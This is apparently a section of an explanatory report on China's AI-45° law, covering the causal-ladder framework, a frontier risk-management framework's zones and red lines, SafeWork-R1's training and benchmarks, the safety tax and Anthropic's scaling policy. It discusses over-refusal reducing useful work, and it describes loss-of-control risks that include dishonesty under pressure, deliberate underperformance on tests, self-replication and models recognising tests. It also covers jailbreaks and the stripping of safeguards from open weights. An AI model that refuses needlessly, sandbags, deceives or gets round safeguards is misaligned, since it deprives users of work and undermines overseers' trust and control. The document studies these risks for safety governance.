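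The top layer is the reflectable layer, where the system examines its own conduct. In one of its techniques, called value reflection in the paper, a model reviews what it does and keeps revising its understanding of human values. For instance, an agent asked to free up disk space might stop before deleting a large folder and consider what would happen if the folder held the only backup. The layer also includes world models, which help a system predict the consequences of its actions. Logogram sees similarities between this layer and Western research, including Constitutional AI, in which a model consults written principles.

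The match with Pearl is weakest at this layer. In Pearl's hierarchy, the same person can ask all three kinds of question about the same thing. In the causal ladder, the reasoner changes from researchers, who intervene on the system at the intervenable layer, to the system, which reflects on itself at the reflectable layer. There is also no proof that techniques at a higher layer can do everything that lower ones can. A model that is good at reflection might still reach a bad conclusion by reflecting, and its developers would still want to be able to look inside it.

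Counterfactual questions may be easier to answer about AI than about people. A researcher who has saved a model's exact state can rerun it with one word of the request changed, which no doctor can do with a patient. Pearl's reasons for putting counterfactuals at the top do not show that the reflectable layer is the hardest to build, though it could be.

Zhou and his colleagues also changed their view of how far the field had progressed. In July, according to Gao and colleagues, Zhou said that current techniques were mostly at the first stage, with some attempts at the second. Logogram reports that by December the authors thought OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had brought the state of the art at least partly into the reflectable layer. Apparently developers can reach the top layer without finishing the middle one, so the layers look more like three kinds of work that can go on at the same time.

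### Five levels of trustworthiness

The paper also defines five levels of trustworthy artificial general intelligence: perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. These levels describe what people can trust a system to do, whereas the ladder's layers are categories of techniques.

A driverless van illustrates the five levels. At the perception level, people can trust the van to recognise a child beside the road, and at the reasoning level, to work out that the child may run after a ball. At the decision-making level, they can trust it to slow down in time. At the autonomy level, they can trust it to keep behaving well on a long unsupervised trip, including in situations its makers did not foresee, and at the collaboration level, to work safely with other vehicles and with people. The authors expect systems to depend more on the intervenable and reflectable layers as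 they move up the levels.

A developer could use the levels to follow the 45° line without scoring anything out of 100, by letting a system do only the kinds of thing that people can already trust it to do. If people can trust the van's decisions but not its behaviour on long unsupervised trips, the van would keep a human supervisor. Capability and safety would then be at equal levels, not just improving at equal rates. This approach would need a test for each level, and tests of autonomy and collaboration would be hard to design because the situations that matter most are ones nobody has thought of.

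### Objections to the ladder

Logogram has published the most detailed criticism of the ladder and questions how it sorts some methods. Its main example is machine unlearning, a set of methods for removing knowledge or behaviour from a trained model. The ladder puts unlearning in the approximate alignment layer and reinforcement learning from human feedback in the intervenable layer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that would get high ratings. Yet unlearning often works by further training the model to avoid unwanted behaviour, which is not fundamentally different from training on human feedback.

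The July speech strengthens this criticism. According to Gao and colleagues, Zhou put the most advanced techniques for aligning models with human preferences at the first stage. Learning from human feedback is the standard technique of that kind, so it seems to have moved up a layer in five months although the technique hadn't changed. Pearl's distinctions don't explain the move either. All training changes a model, so in that sense supervised fine-tuning, unlearning and learning from feedback are all interventions.

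Logogram also objects to where the paper's diagram places counterfactual interpretability, which it seems to treat as a more advanced form of mechanistic interpretability. The term usually refers to methods for explaining the decisions of older and simpler machine-learning systems, for example by telling a rejected borrower what income would have got them the loan. Mechanistic interpretability arose later, to deal with large neural networks.

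Another complaint is that some of the entries are research goals and not yet working methods. Logogram gives mechanistic interpretability as one example. Another is scalable oversight, which aims to let people supervise AI systems whose work is too difficult or too plentiful for them to check directly. Developers can already use supervised fine-tuning, but researchers are still working out how to do scalable oversight. Logogram adds that it is unclear how well any of the listed techniques would work on truly human-level systems, and concludes that the framework points to helpful areas of research without giving a detailed plan.

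In their defence, the authors call their work a position paper and say that the framework still needs validation. This is a good answer to the complaint about research goals, since a roadmap should include things that nobody has achieved yet. It would have helped to mark which parts those were, so that readers could distinguish them from tools that already exist.

It answers the complaint about sorting less well, because a classification has to group similar things together before anyone can test it. If two engineers can reasonably place the same technique on different layers, they can't agree on how high up the ladder a system is. Validation would then mean checking whether systems with techniques from the higher layers cause less harm than equally capable systems without them.

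## The 2025 framework that gave each zone its rules

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* for any developer to use. Yang and colleagues had put the red and yellow lines on a chart seven months earlier, but apart from calling for stricter testing, they said little about what a developer should do on reaching one. The framework has rules for the green, yellow and red zones and a procedure for deciding which zone a model is in.

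The latest version, 2.0, is dated July 2026. It may have been one of the five results released on 19 July at a safety forum during that year's World AI Conference. *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (Wang Chen and Gao Boyuan, 2026), a report for the state broadcaster CCTV, describes the results as ranging from technical tools and grading standards to emergency plans, but does not name them.

The laboratory's test results and the framework have separate version numbers, which are easy to confuse. The project's website, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, lists "F1.5" as current. F1.5 is the February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which updates the tests but not the rules.

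In November 2026, Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI added a companion for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the stages of version 2.0 and identifies the rules that stop working once a model's parameters are public.

### Identifying the risks

The framework has six stages: risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. In the first stage, a developer lists the ways its system could cause serious harm. AI45Lab sorts these into four domains by the source of the threat.

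- **Misuse:** outsiders exploit the model on purpose, as when a fraudster uses it to imitate a victim's relatives.
- **Loss of control:** the model tends to undermine human control. This domain also covers a gradual decline in human oversight, with no dramatic moment of rebellion.
- **Accidents:** an operator makes a mistake or the model misjudges something in critical infrastructure. For example, a model that runs a waterworks might misread a sensor and add too much chlorine.
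- **Systemic risks:** the technology spreads faster than institutions can adapt, even if no single model does anything wrong. Employers might replace staff faster than the benefits system can cope with, for instance.

Tse and colleagues cover only misuse and accidents because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes the other two domains worse. They say they will add them if evidence appears. Leaving out loss of control is surprising, since anyone who downloads a model can run it without the monitoring its developer relied on.

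### Writing a red line for a cyberattack

At the second stage, the developer sets the red and yellow lines. These now depend on how close an unacceptable outcome is, and no longer on a position on the 2024 chart. The developer connects the outcome to a particular model through E-T-C analysis, which describes a threat scenario in three parts:

- **Deployment environment (E):** where the model runs, who uses it and what oversight there is.
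- **Threat source (T):** the person, fault or tendency that could set off the harm.
- **Enabling capability (C):** what the model can do, without added safeguards, that makes the harm possible.

As an invented example, suppose a developer is worried about an attack on a city's electricity supply. The threat source is a criminal gang that wants a ransom and has two competent programmers. The environment is a power company whose office network connects to the computers that run its substations, and a model the gang can use unobserved. The enabling capability is finding an unknown flaw in the company's software, writing code to exploit it and getting from the office network to the substations. The red line might be that the model makes it realistic for a gang with ordinary skills to black out a city.

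The yellow line depends on what the gang is missing. Tse and colleagues tell developers to concentrate on bottleneck capabilities, the ones that most directly determine whether the harm can happen. This gang can write its own phishing emails, so a model that writes better ones adds little, but the gang can't find new flaws. A sensible yellow line would therefore be crossed when the model, with its safeguards off, can find and exploit such flaws in a replica of the company's network, even if it still needs help to reach the substations. The developer would then have some time to strengthen its safeguards before a later model could carry out the rest of the attack.

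Red lines defined by outcome are hard to apply because a developer has to judge whether an outcome, such as a blackout, has become realistic before it happens. Tse and colleagues recommend judging all the dimensions together instead of setting a separate test for each. This allows for cases that nobody foresaw, but two careful people could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the model has crossed a red line.

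The answer can also depend on how the developer releases the model. The gang has no access if the developer admits only vetted security firms and watches what they do, but publishing the weights gives everyone access at once. Tse and colleagues distinguish four kinds of user when the weights are published: ordinary users, who rely on published tricks for getting round safeguards; skilled developers with a single powerful machine; professional teams; and actors with resources like those of the original developer. The gang may not know how to remove a model's safeguards, but a professional team could do it and post the modified model online for the gang to download.

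Tse and colleagues add a fourth dimension, societal resilience, which is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. A city can tolerate a more dangerous model if its engineers can run the substations by hand. They set the threshold at the point where the other three dimensions together exceed what the affected society can absorb. But someone can download an open-weight model in a city with good backups and use it against a city with none, so a cautious developer would have to consider the most vulnerable places.

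### Which risks have red lines

Version 2.0 has red lines for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The table roughly matches these with the abilities and behaviour that AI45Lab tests and with the closest of the five red lines that scientists agreed on in Beijing in 2024.

| Area with red lines | What the laboratory tests | Closest 2024 red line |
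|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Finding hidden "flags" in deliberately vulnerable systems; carrying out attacks autonomously | Cyberattacks |
| Biological and chemical risks | Hazardous knowledge and reasoning; spotting and fixing errors in laboratory procedures | Assisting weapon development |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting the opinions of people or other models through dialogue | None |
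| Loss of control | Dishonesty under pressure; deliberately doing badly in tests; uncontrolled AI research; self-replication | Autonomous replication or improvement; power seeking; deception |

Persuasion is the clearest addition to the 2024 list. The treatment of weapons looks narrower, since the Beijing scientists referred to weapons of mass destruction in general, while version 2.0 has no separate line for nuclear weapons. The laboratory also tests whether groups of models collude in fraud, which doesn't clearly belong to any of these areas.

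The framework identifies accidents and systemic risks at its first stage, but none of its red lines is specifically for either. Such lines would be hard to write. Job losses, a systemic risk, could reach an intolerable level through thousands of employers' decisions, and testing one model wouldn't show when. A line for accidents seems easier to write, because a developer could at least describe the failure of a waterworks as an unacceptable outcome.

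### What each zone requires

The third stage is analysis, in which the developer gathers evidence about whether a model has reached a line. This happens before development, before deployment and after deployment. For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues also call for new tests after any material change to the training data, training methods, model design, available tools or method of release. For example, a model that was harmless as a chatbot may need retesting once it can run programs.

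At the evaluation stage, the developer puts the model in a zone. The table compares the framework's general rules with the companion's rules for open weights.

| Zone | General rule | Rule for open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with continued monitoring | Full release, if the risk is acceptable even after others have modified the model |
| Yellow | Stronger safeguards, authorisation and controlled deployment | Staged release, access for vetted researchers, or access through the developer's servers while it considers releasing the weights |
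| Red | Suspension of development, deployment or both until the risk falls | Suspension of release until the developer has re-evaluated the model |

The general red rule lets a company suspend either development or deployment. If it suspends only deployment, it can keep training the model and using it in-house. That may be reasonable if the worry is that criminals will get hold of the model. It is much less reassuring if the model has crossed a loss-of-control line, because the company's own staff and computers would be exposed to it first. The red rule did not apply to any model in the first round of tests, because all of them were in the green or yellow zone, according to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*.

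A developer can move a model to a safer zone by adding safeguards and evaluating it again, as many times as necessary. In the yellow zone, version 2.0 relies on identity checks for users, restrictions on the model's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where and how people deploy it. All three depend on the developer controlling access, and Tse and colleagues point out that developers lose this control when they release a model's weights, as the laboratory does with its Intern models.

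The companion therefore shifts most of the work to before release. Filtering hazardous material out of the training data is one of the more durable safeguards, because nobody can reactivate an ability that the model never learned. Models trained this way resist later tampering much better than models patched after training, though a user can still give them dangerous information and ask for help with it. Removing knowledge after training is less reliable. Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on as few as ten unrelated examples undid the effects of leading removal methods.

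Staged release is the other main option. Z.AI used it for its model GLM-5.3 in August 2026, citing the risk of harmful uses. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then other users got access through Z.AI's servers. The company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Staging gives the developer time to find problems and defenders time to prepare. But after the weights are published, the developer can't contain the model or suspend it, even if it later finds that the model belongs in the red zone.

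### How much of the 45° line is left

The framework deals better than the 2024 chart with the closely monitored agent that can break into networks and the chatbot that leaks customers' addresses. The agent's ability would probably put it past a yellow line, and whether it also crossed the red line would depend on whether criminals could get access to it. The chatbot would cross none of the red lines, because the framework is about catastrophes. It is still a bad product, but its leaks are a matter for privacy law.

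These improvements mean giving up the diagonal, because a developer who follows the procedure never gives a model an overall safety score to compare with its capability. A new model that is much better at translating poetry is more capable, but it needs extra safeguards only if the improvement also makes one of the threat scenarios more realistic. The chart also leaves out the environment, the threat source and societal resilience, although each can move a model from one zone to another.

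The framework also omits Zhou's upper limit, so no zone covers a developer that is too cautious. The green zone comes closest, since it lets a developer release a low-risk model with routine precautions, but a developer that holds the model back for another year breaks no rule.

The framework keeps the idea that stronger abilities need stronger safeguards. The requirement increases at the yellow line and again at the red line, and it applies to dangerous abilities rather than capability in general. The red zone is also stricter than the 45° line, at least if the developer suspends development. Capability then has to stay fixed while safety improves, so the model's path on the 2024 chart would go straight up. This is closer to requiring equal levels of safety and capability than equal rates of improvement, since a model that is too dangerous can't leave the red zone just by improving in both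 respects.

Open weights also raise a problem for anyone who still wants to follow the diagonal. Tse and colleagues use the term "safety gap" for the difference between a model's dangerous capabilities with its safeguards intact and with them removed, and cite evidence that the gap widens as models get bigger. A developer could keep safety level with capability through several generations and still release a more dangerous model each time, because others can remove the safeguards that kept each model on the diagonal.

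Another of the companion's ideas fits the law badly. Tse and colleagues want the most intensive checks for open-weight models that are more capable than the best closed ones, standard checks for models that match them, and lighter checks for models well below them. The amount of safety work would then depend partly on what other companies have built. A model that needed an outside audit in January might need only a simple evaluation by December, although it could do the same damage. This is partly reasonable, because a model adds little risk if criminals can easily get the same help elsewhere. But they can't get the same help from a closed model that refuses criminal requests and reports suspicious users, even if it is more capable. Tse and colleagues also acknowledge that small additions to risk can build up over many releases, so they recommend reviewing the thresholds periodically.

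### Who decides, and who has to comply

The developer decides whether its own model has crossed a line. The governance stage of version 2.0 focuses on internal risk committees, review boards and assigned responsibilities. These could make a real difference, particularly if a board can overrule the people who want to launch a product. But the members work for, or at least answer to, a company that loses money when they put a model in the red zone. Judging whether a model has crossed a line also takes considerable discretion, so a committee under pressure could reach a convenient answer without falsifying anything.

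Outside checks are weaker. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* says that developers' assessments of their own models aren't standardised or independently verified. It introduces a platform, launched by Concordia AI in 2025, that tracks models from 15 leading developers for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Concordia AI released a second version in July 2026 and reported in August that several models had crossed a key threshold. It can embarrass a developer by reporting this, but it can't stop a release. Concordia AI also co-wrote the framework, so it is poorly placed to judge whether the framework's lines are in the right place.

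The framework is voluntary, and Chinese companies' record on other voluntary commitments is not encouraging. At the May 2024 summit in Seoul, developers from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, written after the 2025 conference, found that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled its commitments, though it called compliance patchy worldwide. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, and none is from mainland China.

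The Chinese cybersecurity news site Secrss (2025) reported that a separate document, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, was released at the 2025 conference by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, with Shanghai AI Laboratory and other bodies. The document extended the Chinese industry's December 2024 promises to cover frontier risks and international cooperation. The institute planned to encourage compliance through disclosure and testing. A company can sign the document without agreeing to the rules for the three zones, so signing it doesn't count as adopting the laboratory's framework.

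It is hard to name a company that has adopted that framework. Zhou's publications page at Tsinghua University describes *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* as "adopted by international AI safety institutions", but it lists none, and the claim is about the test report, not the rules. Better evidence of adoption would be a developer announcing, before releasing a model, which zone it had put the model in and why.

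Z.AI has come closest, having signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu AI, and publicly endorsed the zones and their reasoning by co-writing the companion. However, its staged release of GLM-5.3 came three months before the companion, so it shows that Z.AI was already willing to delay publishing weights, not that the rules made it do so. The companion consists of recommendations, and Tse and colleagues leave open who is responsible when somebody modifies a downloaded model and does harm with it.

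## SafeWork-R1, a model trained to raise safety and capability together

In July 2025, the month the risk framework came out, Shanghai AI Laboratory presented SafeWork-R1 as a demonstration of the AI-45° law. The model accepts text and pictures and writes out its reasoning before it answers. The paper *SafeWork-R1* (Wang, 2025) claims that developers don't have to give up capability to get safety. If they did, the law would be much harder to follow, because a company that made its models safer would lose customers to one that didn't.

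### How SafeLadder trains the model

The laboratory's training method, SafeLadder, starts from a finished model, in this case Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model with 72 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba.

The developers first fine-tuned SafeWork-R1 on worked solutions to teach it to reason in steps. They took some solutions from public collections in mathematics and logic and had stronger models write others. Programs or other models checked the answers, and the developers threw out repetitive or incoherent reasoning.

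Next came reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers to a prompt and training makes the better ones more likely. Each answer *y* to a prompt *x* earns a reward *R*, and what counts is its advantage over the model's average answer:

*A*(*x*, *y*) = *R*(*x*, *y*) − E[*R*(*x*, *y*′)]

If the model's answers to a question score 0.6 on average, an answer that scores 0.9 has an advantage of 0.3, and training makes the model more likely to give that answer. The algorithm limits how much a single update can change the model.

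This learning first strengthened general ability alone, then trained safety, values and general ability together. The developers chose this order because they had noticed that models tend to lose their safety when they are later trained on harder tasks. They also expected a more capable model to understand instructions better and so avoid some unsafe answers.

The reward came largely from three verifiers, which are models trained to judge answers, covering safety, values and knowledge. The knowledge verifier penalises lucky guesses. To train it, the developers started with about 120,000 questions, kept those that the starting model answered inconsistently, and treated an answer as good only if it was correct and confident. The total reward also included scores for attention to the picture, helpfulness and format, with similar weights so that no part would dominate.

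A third round of training favoured shorter reasoning. Reasoning models often write down sensitive material before giving a safe answer, such as listing the ingredients of a bomb and then declining to help. The developers sorted the answers to each question by length and shifted some of the reward from the longer half to the shorter half.

The last round taught the model to search the web and to judge how confident it should be. The developers wanted accuracy and reliability, meaning that the model's confidence should match how often it is right. They set a target of 0.9 for reliability and adjusted its weight λ after each update:

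λ(new) = λ(old) × exp(β(0.9 − *U*))

Here *U* is the reliability reached so far and β sets the speed of adjustment. The weight grows while reliability is below the target and shrinks once it is above. This is the part of SafeLadder most like the AI-45° law, including the law's upper limit, because it corrects a measured shortfall in one goal and then eases off. It can do this because it has a defined scale and target, which Zhou did not specify in the speech.

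SafeLadder also includes checks that run while the model is answering. At each step the model proposes four ways to continue, and three small models score them for safety, values and knowledge. Another component combines the scores, giving safety most of the weight when a request looks dangerous. These checks raised the model's score on 1,000 safety prompts from 77.1 to 93.8. The size of the gain shows that training alone had left a good deal of unsafe behaviour in place. Users can also edit a faulty line of the model's reasoning and have it answer again.

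### What the scores show

The developers compared SafeWork-R1 with its starting model and with leading proprietary models that have since been replaced. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Model | Safety (four tests) | Capability (five tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (starting model) | 63.4 | 61.2 |
| SafeWork-R1 | 89.2 | 68.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.1 | 64.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.6 | 84.2 |
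| Claude Opus 4 | 75.3 | 72.6 |
| GPT-4o | 68.7 | 49.3 |

SafeWork-R1 had the best safety average of the six models, 89.2, and came third on capability. A model couldn't have reached that average by refusing everything, because one of the safety tests, XSTest, checks that it answers harmless questions that merely sound dangerous. The largest safety gain, from 38.2 to 90.5, was on SIUO, where a harmless text and a harmless picture are dangerous in combination. For example, someone might send a photograph taken at a cliff edge and ask how to improve the pose. The largest capability gain, from 40.4 to 59.9, was on olympiad problems.

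The developers' headline figure of a 46.54% improvement in safety must be a relative gain, because only SIUO rose by that many points and the average on the four tests rose by 25.8 points.

On Zhou's chart, SafeWork-R1 scored 7.7 points higher for capability and 25.8 points higher for safety than the model it started from, a move at an angle of about 73°. The starting model was already two points above the 45° line, so its safety did not lag its capability on these tests. SafeWork-R1 finished 20 points above the line, and Zhou said nobody should stay above it for long. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were both within three points of the line. But on the tests behind the chart in *R²AI*, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4 scored much higher for capability than for safety, so whether a model counts as balanced depends heavily on which tests are chosen.

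### Results that count against the claim

SafeWork-R1's result on IFEval is the clearest evidence against the claim that safety and capability rise together. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, such as keeping an answer under a hundred words. SafeWork-R1 scored 74.9, down from the starting model's 86.3. The developers say this is not a significant drop, but at 11.4 points it is larger than the model's average capability gain of 7.7 points. People who use a model for office work might well notice this drop more than better olympiad results.

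The developers also applied SafeLadder to three other models, and the results mostly support their claim that safety and capability can improve together. On one test, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek complied with 62% of harmful requests before the training and 0.2% after. It gained 7.1 points in competition mathematics and 8.6 in programming, but lost 1.0 and 1.4 points on two other capability tests. A small version with seven billion parameters became much safer, scored the same on graduate-level science questions, and improved on the other four capability tests.

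The results on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, are harder to trust. In attacks spread over several messages, SafeWork-R1 gave harmless answers 90% of the time, against 61% for its starting model and 81% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The judge was the same safety verifier that had rewarded SafeWork-R1 in training, so training had pushed the model towards answers that verifier would pass. When the developers read some of the conversations, they found occasional harmful content that the verifier had not rated as very harmful. They acknowledge this as a limitation of the method.

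### A cost that the comparison could hide

Comparing the finished model with the starting model can't show whether safety training cost anything, because the developers trained for capability as well. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the cost, known as the safety tax, in a way that separates the two:

Δ = *J*(θ) − *J*(θ₀)

*J* is reasoning performance, θ₀ is the model just before safety training and θ is the model after it. If Δ is negative, safety training has made the model worse at reasoning.

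In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the stages separately. They took reasoning models that others had built from an ordinary model, trained them on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests, and tested them again. The table shows the results for one of them, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, after training on short, immediate refusals.

| Stage | Graduate-level science questions answered correctly | Harmful requests given harmful answers |
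|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.4% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 55.6% | 50.7% |
| After safety training | 40.4% | 6.3% |

Safety training erased everything the model had gained from reasoning training. A reader who compared only the first and last rows would miss this loss and see only the improvement in safety. With another model, Huang and colleagues found that training on short refusals lowered reasoning accuracy by 31 points on average and left 1% of answers harmful. Training on refusals with long reasoning attached lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but 31% of answers were still harmful.

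The laboratory's developers cite this work as the view they oppose, but the two results are compatible. Huang and colleagues trained for safety alone, after training for reasoning, and they limit their conclusion to that sequence. SafeLadder kept training general ability alongside safety, which may be why its capability scores held up. Training a second model with the same stages and computing power but no safety data would test this. If that model scored 75 for capability, safety training would have lowered SafeWork-R1's score by about six points, even though SafeWork-R1 still beat its starting model.

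Other researchers have reduced the safety tax but have not clearly eliminated it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that a slight loss of capability remains even with the better methods. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists remedies that include keeping the parameters most important for reasoning frozen during safety training. It also cites evidence that shorter safety reasoning gives a better trade-off, which is consistent with SafeLadder's emphasis on brevity.

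The amount of safety training matters as well. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes agents that operate a computer. With capability training alone, an agent completed 49.0% of its tasks and avoided 6.7% of attacks. Adding examples of refusals raised attack avoidance to 67.7% and lowered task completion only slightly, to 48.5%. With still more refusals, the agent completed only 43.2% of tasks and avoided 66.7% of attacks. The extra refusals reduced capability without improving safety, which is the kind of result Zhou's upper limit is supposed to prevent.

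### From one model to the long run

Even if safety training did not reduce SafeWork-R1's capability, it is only one training run, and the AI-45° law is about the long run. *R²AI* proposes a way to sustain progress over many upgrades. A developer starts with a system whose behaviour is verifiably within a safety margin, ensures that each upgrade returns to that margin, and repeats this indefinitely. If an upgrade crosses a red line, the developer halts, redefines the margin and rebuilds from a version that passes.

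The plan calls this "continual safety by induction", after the method of proof in mathematics. Induction works only if the step is valid from every starting point. SafeLadder has been tried on four starting models, with between 7 and 78 billion parameters. It improved their test scores, but better scores are much weaker evidence than a verified margin. The main model was also well behind Gemini 2.5 Pro in capability, so its results are weak evidence about what happens at the frontier. A far more capable model might recognise that it was being tested, or be able to do kinds of harm that the tests don't cover. None of the four safety tests checks for self-replication or deceiving developers, two of the dangers that the red lines are meant to prevent.

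The laboratory has since tried improving safety in repeated steps. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated loop that attacks a model, tries out training recipes against the successful attacks and adopts the recipe with the largest safety gain. The loop accepts an update only if it raises safety, preserves the model's ability to follow instructions, which declined in SafeWork-R1, and doesn't make the model refuse too many harmless requests. It compares each version with the original model so that small losses can't build up unnoticed over many rounds.

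Across four models, the loop cut the success rate of a multi-message attack absent from training from 86% to 31%. The attack succeeded 57% of the time against GPT-5.6-Luna, the most resistant frontier model in the comparison. The four models' general ability stayed about the same, so they moved almost straight up on Zhou's chart. This helps safety catch up with capability, but it doesn't test whether safety can keep pace as capability grows. Zheng and colleagues warn that safety training for one version of a model doesn't necessarily carry over to the next.

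### How new the method is

Logogram doubts that SafeWork-R1 is as distinctive as the laboratory suggests. Safety by design usually means a different architecture or mathematical guarantees about behaviour. SafeWork-R1 was instead trained by fine-tuning on worked reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, and Logogram sees no obvious fundamental difference between this and how developers normally train frontier models. It adds that most of the laboratory's other SafeWork research, such as work on checking AI-written code and saving computing power, has little to do with the major risks.

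The developers say that SafeLadder gives a model its own safety reasoning, while older methods only teach it what people prefer. They measured how much the model's internal activity at each step revealed about a safe final answer, and found sudden peaks, often at words like "Legal", "Avoid" and "Remember". These peaks, which they call safety "aha" moments, are their main evidence. But such words are common in cautious answers anyway. On the laboratory's own causal ladder, the finding shows only association, not the effect of an intervention.

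The criticism seems right about the methods, but it matters more for the slogan "Make Safe AI" than for the law. A developer can raise safety and capability together with ordinary methods, which are easier for other companies to copy.

*Safin-1* (2026), from the same laboratory, comes closer to safety by design. Its models save snapshots of their internal state as they read, then retrieve the relevant ones later. This raised the average score on ten capability tests by 2.4 points in a small model and 2.1 in a larger one. The developers then froze each model and trained an extra "Safety State", which the model retrieves in the same way as the snapshots. This cut the success rate of jailbreaks by 42.3% and 52.3% in the two models.

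The memory design raised the capability score, and the Safety State separately raised the safety score. The Safety State is detachable, which makes it easy to update but presumably just as easy to remove from an openly released model. *Safin-1* describes the work as only an initial exploration.

### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

All these results depend on the assumption that a safety score measures something other than capability. If it didn't, safety scores would rise with capability, and a developer could appear to follow the AI-45° law just by training bigger models.

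Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Safetywashing* with a few dozen models of that time. They combined each model's results on 12 capability benchmarks into one score, weighted to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. They then calculated how closely the ranking by capability matched the ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means more capable models always did better on safety, and −1 means they always did worse.

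| Benchmark | A good score means that the model | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognises right and wrong in everyday situations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| CrowS-Pairs | shows little stereotyping | 0.29 |
| Human jailbreaks | resists prompts that people wrote to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
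| WMDP, biosecurity | lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. Such benchmarks make it easy to present capability gains as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". Their results also show that it is wrong to assume smarter models are safer overall, because more capable models knew more about weapons and were more sycophantic.

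Some of SafeWork-R1's safety gain may simply reflect greater capability. Its biggest safety gain was on SIUO, which requires a model to work out what a picture and a sentence mean together, so better reasoning should help. The jailbreak gains are harder to explain this way, since in 2024 more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak.

Later studies of model behavior have mostly found that safety and capability are separate. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to take dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general quality.

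In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four agent safety benchmarks on up to 22 models and found that how closely safety scores track capability can depend on the scoring rule. In one benchmark, models read records of what agents did and judge whether it was unsafe. Accuracy across all records correlated at 0.71 with scores on a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records that models correctly judged safe correlated at only 0.16. On the benchmark's official score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models with valid results.

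Another of the four benchmarks counts an agent as safe to the extent that it fails to complete harmful tasks, whether it refused or wasn't capable enough. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models in the study, received the highest safety score. But capability alone didn't determine the scores. Amazon's Nova-Lite scored 0.76 and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 0.31, though they did about equally well on graduate-level science questions.

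Wang and colleagues also warn that small samples can mislead. Across seven models, two of their safety measures appeared to trade off strongly, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was 0.02 when they used 18 models. The comparison of SafeWork-R1 with five other models is therefore too small to show any general relationship between safety and capability.

Newer models show the same separation. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models deal with human rights in people's actual lives, found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability, but its average score for avoiding harm was 0.09 lower. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most capable of the 15 models and had the widest gap between its two scores. Developers therefore can't rely on capability training to improve safety, which supports Zhou's view that safety needs work of its own. The results also make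 it more likely that most of SafeWork-R1's safety gains came from its safety training, except on tests like SIUO that require a lot of reasoning.

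## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy compared with the 45° line

Under a responsible scaling policy, a developer names a few abilities that could lead to a catastrophe, tests its models for them, and specifies which safeguards a model with such an ability must have. This doesn't require an overall safety score. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023, about ten months before Zhou proposed the 45° line. Yang and colleagues meant their yellow line to complement these policies, but the same model can pass under a policy and fail under the 45° line, or the reverse.

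### Threshold, test, safeguards and promise

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses one capability threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. A higher threshold covers new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists.

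According to METR, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet partly with uplift trials, which measure how much better novices do at a task with the model's help. Anthropic also tested whether the model could automate some of the work of acquiring a pathogen. A weak result is reassuring only if the testers drew out the model's full capabilities, and seven of the twelve companies whose policies METR compared say they will try to do so.

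Anthropic applies its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections at the lower biological threshold. Separate models screen requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Trusted users can get exemptions, so a vaccine researcher can still get ordinary help. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, and it guards the model's parameters because a thief could run the model without the screening.

Under the original policy, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research organisation GovAI. Anthropic could then not have advanced capability further until its safeguards were ready, however long that took.

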